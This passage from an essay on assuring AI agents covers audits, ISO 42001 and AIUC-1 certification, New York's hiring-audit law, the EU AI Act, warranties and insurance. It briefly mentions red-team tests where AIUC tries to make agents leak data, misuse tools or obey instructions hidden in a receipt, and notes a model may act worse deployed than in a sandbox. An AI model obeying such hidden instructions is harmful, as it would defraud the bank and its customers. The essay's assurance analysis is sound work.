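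Auditors may also lack independence. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at AAL-3, which is consistent with the results from Gujarat, and they urge rapid work on alternatives to company funding for the whole field. They also warn that an auditor may be lenient with a company to avoid losing access, a risk that applies to METR. Several of them work for METR and other organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing, although their proposal would also place tighter rules on their own employers.

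Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If a second team can repeat a test and get the same result, a buyer doesn't have to rely so much on the first team's judgement.

Even an AAL-4 audit of the developer wouldn't cover the start-up that turned the developer's model into a refund agent. The start-up and the bank decide which systems the agent can reach and which passwords it has. Limiting the agent's account to the records of disputed charges would greatly reduce what the bank could lose if the model behaves worse in deployment than it did in Anthropic's sandbox.

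## Certificates, insurance and warranties for AI products

The bank still needs evidence about the refund agent itself. The start-up could get a certificate for how it manages AI, or one for the agent. It could also promise to pay for the agent's failures, or buy insurance to cover them.

### A certificate for the company or for the agent

ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To be certified, a company has to show an outside certifier that it has AI policies, people responsible for them, and a process for finding and reducing risks. Companies use the certificate in bids and customers' security reviews, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*.

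The bank may infer from the certificate that the start-up has a procedure for, say, approving a new version of its agent, but not how often the agent makes mistakes. The certifier examines the company's procedures and doesn't have to test the agent. The audit firm Sensiba says ISO 42001 doesn't measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work, or how badly the agent fails when they don't. Sensiba sells audits for both kinds of certificate, so it profits if customers decide they need two, but its description of ISO 42001 is fair.

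AIUC-1 is a standard for individual AI agents. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors. Fortune (2025) reported that the company planned to build insurance, audits and certification for agents together. An AIUC-1 certificate is evidence that someone tried to make a particular agent misbehave and found the results acceptable.

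National accreditation bodies approve the firms that certify companies against ISO 42001, whereas AIUC itself approves the auditors for AIUC-1. AIUC-1's status as a standard therefore rests on AIUC's own authority, as the security specialist Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

### How an agent gets an AIUC-1 certificate

The vendor first chooses which agent to certify, and with which tools and data. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor has a lot of discretion. The start-up could certify a version that only recommends refunds and then sell the bank a version that also pays them.

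The agent and its vendor then have to meet more than 50 requirements in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Some requirements are for documents, such as a plan for dealing with AI failures, and others are for technical safeguards, such as limits on which tools the agent can use. AIUC's staff look for gaps and help the vendor close them, according to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). Schellman, the first firm approved to audit against the standard, says the whole process usually takes four to eight weeks.

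Next, AIUC attacks the agent, trying to make it invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools or obey instructions hidden in text. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports more than 5,000 test scenarios, though many are variations on the same attack. Mindgard sells security testing for AI, so it benefits from interest in the standard.

These tests are useful to a bank that fears a fraudster will hide instructions in a receipt, but they are much weaker evidence about ordinary mistakes. An agent that never invents a transaction or exceeds its permissions could still misapply the bank's refund rules in one case in ten. AIUC also helped the vendor repair the agent before the tests, so a pass is evidence about the repaired agent, which may still fail against attacks the vendor hasn't seen.

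An audit firm then reviews the evidence, including the agent's code, settings and activity logs, and writes a report. Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services* explains that the report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The vendor chooses the auditor, as it does for SOC 2, so auditors have the same reason to be lenient.

The certificate lasts 12 months. To keep it, the vendor needs outside tests at least every three months, according to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*. AIUC also revises the standard every quarter, and in January 2026 it added requirements for agents that speak. This is much faster than the Common Criteria scheme, but a vendor that replaces its agent's model the day after a test could still run an untested version for three months. Mindgard says AIUC has not published what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest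 quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

A certified vendor can also buy insurance through AIUC. Cover goes up to $50 million per customer, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the think tank CSIS.

### KPMG's certificate and the evidence so far

In August 2026 KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to get an AIUC-1 certificate. The certificate covers aIQ Capture, an agent that interviews KPMG's staff by voice and turns their expertise into material that colleagues can use. The agent went through more than 900 tests. Aisha Tahirkheli, who oversees the responsible use of AI at KPMG's US firm, told CFO Dive that the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. She added that the certificate "doesn't actually eliminate or provide immunity from risks",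 and that KPMG would still need monitoring, testing and human accountability.

Her caution is justified. The 900 tests were deliberately difficult situations rather than a random sample of the agent's work, and the agent may have failed some of them without revealing a major vulnerability. If it had passed 900 randomly sampled tests, KPMG could be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one case in 300. Even then, if the tests were divided evenly among nine kinds of failure, they would rule out only failure rates above about 3% for each kind.

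KPMG also joined AIUC's consortium, a group of more than 250 corporate security leaders who help shape the standard. These leaders know what can go wrong with agents, but those whose companies hold the certificate have a reason to oppose requirements their own agents would fail.

Other holders include the legal AI company Harvey and the coding tools Cursor and Lovable. The accounting software company BlackLine joined them in November, according to Bramwell's *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (2026).

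The standard gained a more influential supporter in October, when the AICPA, which sets the rules for SOC 2 reports, announced a joint certification with AIUC. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents, Bramwell reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The combination is sensible because SOC 2 covers a company's controls and AIUC-1 covers the agent's behaviour. However, many buyers will recognise the AICPA's name, so the partnership could raise trust in AIUC-1 before anyone knows how well the standard works.

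Nobody appears to have published evidence that certified agents fail less often than others, which isn't surprising for a standard less than 18 months old. If 2% of uncertified agents caused a serious loss each year and certification halved that rate, a study would need roughly 2,300 agents in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference within a year. It would also have to account for self-selection, as studies of Cyber Essentials do.

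AIUC could publish useful figures much sooner, such as the share of agents that fail their first tests and the share of certified agents that fail a quarterly retest. If nearly every agent passed the first time, the certificate would do little to separate good agents from bad ones.

### New York City's compulsory audits

A law could prevent self-selection by requiring every seller or user of a product to publish an audit. New York City has tried this with Local Law 144, which covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Since July 2023, employers using such software have had to get a yearly independent audit for racial and gender bias, publish a summary and tell applicants about the software.

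The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing the share of its members the tool selects by the share for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. In US discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, but anyone who wanted to sue could use that ratio as evidence.

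For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit, and 13 (3.3%) had posted a notice. The others hadn't necessarily broken the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers decide this themselves. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

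Nearly all the published audits had impact ratios above 0.8. This may be because hiring tools are fairer than critics think, or because employers with worse results decided that the law didn't apply to them. The law made the audit compulsory but let employers decide whether they were covered, so they had much the same choice as sellers under a voluntary scheme.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The department depended on complaints but had received only two, and 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline didn't reach the right office.

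Each day without an audit counts as a separate violation, with fines of up to $1,500 a day after the first, so a year without one could cost an employer more than $500,000. But an employer that thinks it has a one in 1,000 chance of paying this would expect to lose only about $550, which is surely less than the price of an audit.

The bank can avoid the city's main mistake by deciding for itself who needs to supply evidence. If it requires every vendor that wants the contract to run its agent on the same test cases, no vendor can exempt itself.

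### Who assesses products under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also requires assessments, but makers will carry out most of them. Before selling a "high-risk" AI system, a maker must show that it meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the type of product determines who does the assessment:

| Product | Assessor | Rules apply from |
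|---|---|---|
| Systems for hiring, credit scoring, education and most other listed uses | The maker | December 2, 2027 |
| Listed biometric systems, such as some face recognition | The maker, if it fully applies the EU's official technical standards; otherwise an outside body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often an outside body | August 2, 2028 |

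CSIS reports that the dates come from an amendment that took effect in July 2026, six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply. The refund agent is probably not high-risk, because the Act lists credit scoring but not disputes over card charges.

High-risk systems carry the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets EU rules, whether the maker or an outside body assessed them. If an outside body was involved, its identification number follows the mark, but few buyers will know to look for it. The maker normally chooses and pays the outside body, so the number doesn't prove the assessment was independent. A maker's own assessment can still be informative because a false one can lead to a fine, but, as in New York, that depends on how likely officials are to check.

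### Promises to pay for failures

As with Grossman's warranties, a promise to pay for failures costs an unreliable seller more than a reliable one. Suppose the start-up promises the bank $1 million if the agent causes a serious loss within a year, for example by leaking customers' records. If the risk is 1%, the promise costs the start-up an expected $10,000. For a competitor whose agent has a 10% risk, the same promise costs an expected $100,000. If the promise wins a contract worth $40,000 in profit before any payout, the start-up has an expected gain of $30,000, while the competitor would have an expected loss of $60,000.

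Now suppose the contract caps the payment at $50,000. The expected costs fall to $500 and $5,000, and the gap shrinks from $90,000 to $4,500. Both vendors will make the promise because it earns them $40,000, so the bank can no longer use it to identify the reliable one. The cap would have to be above $400,000 for the unreliable vendor to lose money.

Low liability caps are normal in AI contracts. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and other model developers have comparable terms, according to CSIS. The terms make an exception for intellectual property claims. If the start-up uses the same clause and the bank pays $50,000 a year, the cap is $50,000.

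A start-up's limited assets also cap what it can pay, even if the contract doesn't include that limit. A start-up that promises $1 million but has only $200,000 can pay at most $200,000. It may not expect to pay even that, because an agent with a 10% yearly risk of a serious loss has a 73% chance of going three years without one, and by then the founders may have sold the company.

Exclusions can weaken a warranty as a signal of reliability as much as caps can. Security companies have offered warranties for years. SentinelOne, for example, promised customers up to $1,000 for each computer hit by ransomware and up to $1 million in total. Woods and Moore (2020), in *Cyber Warranties*, asked whether such warranties correct the market's lack of information or are mainly marketing. The terms limit which attacks and costs are covered and require customers to take precautions. Some conditions are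 reasonable, since a seller shouldn't have to pay if the customer switched the product off. But suppose nine-tenths of the unreliable agent's serious failures come from errors in the underlying model, and the warranty excludes those. The warranty's expected cost falls from $100,000 to $10,000, the same as for a reliable agent with no such errors.

A warranty against frequent failures can work even with a low cap. The insurer Munich Re sells a policy that pays out if an AI system's measured performance falls below an agreed level, and the bank could ask the start-up for something similar. Suppose clerks check a random sample of 400 decisions, and the start-up pays $50,000 if more than 12 (3%) are wrong. An agent that is wrong 2% of the time has about a 6% chance of triggering the payment, so the warranty's expected cost to the start-up is about $3,000. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time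 has about a 96% chance, for an expected cost of about $48,000. The $45,000 difference is ten times the difference for rare losses under the same cap.

Such a contract needs a clear definition of a wrong decision, because the bank would gain from counting doubtful cases as errors. It also does nothing about rare disasters. The bank most needs help with those, because its own pilot is unlikely to reveal them.

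### What insurance adds

An insurer can make a start-up's $1 million promise believable by guaranteeing the money. But the insurer then pays for any failure instead of the start-up, so the promise helps buyers tell good vendors from bad ones only if the insurer charges bad vendors more.

Suppose the insurer charges only enough to cover expected claims. If it can tell the two vendors apart, the reliable one pays $10,000 and the unreliable one pays $100,000, so the promise is as informative as before. If it can't, and half its customers are of each kind, it has to charge everyone $55,000. Neither vendor then buys the insurance when the promise is worth $40,000, and both do when it is worth $60,000, so the bank can't distinguish them in either case.

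Insurance can also make a vendor less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares this effect with the ways insurers reduce losses, such as monitoring policyholders, charging riskier ones more and making them pay part of each claim. The paper finds that insurance has less room to improve safety when harms are small and fall on a vendor's customers, who already punish bad products, and more room when catastrophes harm outsiders. Insurers can still help with ordinary products by making claims about quality credible, since they lose money if they misjudge a product. Trout works for AIUC, though the company didn't fund the research.

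Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that insurers had competed on price and breadth of cover and done little to improve customers' security. The insurers set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. CSIS blames this partly on insurers' inability to see how secure their customers were. AIUC's technical tests could give AI insurers some of the information that cyber insurers lacked.

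Most insurers don't have such information yet, and many are withdrawing AI coverage. In 2026, more than 60 asked US state regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies. According to CSIS, regulators have approved more than 80% of such requests. The bank therefore can't assume that a vendor's general liability policy covers its agent. A policy that covers only the acts of a "user", and defines a user as an employee or contractor, may also not cover what an agent does on its own.

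Insurers have a good reason to limit cover for large losses. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents for $1 million each, and each agent has a 1% risk of failure per year. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million, and will rarely see more than 20. If all the agents run on the same model and would all fail from the same defect, expected claims are still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion. To stay solvent, it has to cap or exclude such losses, so the exclusion may have nothing to do with whether the start-up's agent is reliable.

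### When the standard's author also sells insurance

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, approves the auditors, helps vendors prepare, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. AIUC's founders reply that they lose money if certified agents fail, which gives them a reason to be strict.

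That argument is sound, and website seal sellers had no comparable reason. But its strength depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. Mindgard says AIUC reportedly isn't a licensed insurer. It designs and prices the policies, a partner company pays the claims, and AIUC earns a commission that may be higher when claims are low.

Suppose AIUC would earn $60,000 from certifying and insuring a doubtful agent that has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million loss. If AIUC paid all the claims, it would expect to lose $40,000 overall and should refuse to certify the agent. If it lost only commission equal to a tenth of any claim, it would expect to gain $50,000. If the vendor bought only the certificate, AIUC would bear none of the loss. However, the partner company would pay most of the claims for insured agents, so it has a strong reason to examine AIUC's standards and could stop backing the policies.

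An insurer's interests also differ from the bank's. If the policy covers only losses above $100,000, thousands of wrong $50 refunds may cost the insurer nothing. An organisation that both writes the standard and sells the insurance has more reason to include requirements that prevent insured losses than ones that prevent a cardholder's refund from going missing.

Insurers have helped write good safety standards before. In 1896, fire insurers founded the body behind many American fire codes, and car insurers have funded crash-test research since 1959. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout and AIUC co-founders Dattani and Kvist, cites an earlier example, Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance company of 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. But car insurers pay for the crash tests themselves and publish the ratings, whereas AIUC certifies only vendors that choose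 to apply.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to private certifiers that developers choose and pay. Connecticut is piloting the certifier approach with up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help companies in court without fully protecting them. Under compulsory insurance, insurers would have their own money at risk, but the record of cyber insurance suggests that they also need good information and a willingness to turn customers away.

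The bank could ask the start-up what it pays for its insurance. If about 60% of premiums go towards claims, a premium of $25,000 for $1 million of cover implies about a 1.5% chance of losing the full amount, and a premium of $160,000 implies nearly 10%. This estimate works only if the insurer has examined the agent. Insurers still use revenue, number of employees and past claims to price many technology policies with an AI clause, according to Insurance Thought Leadership, so a low premium may mean only that the start-up is small.
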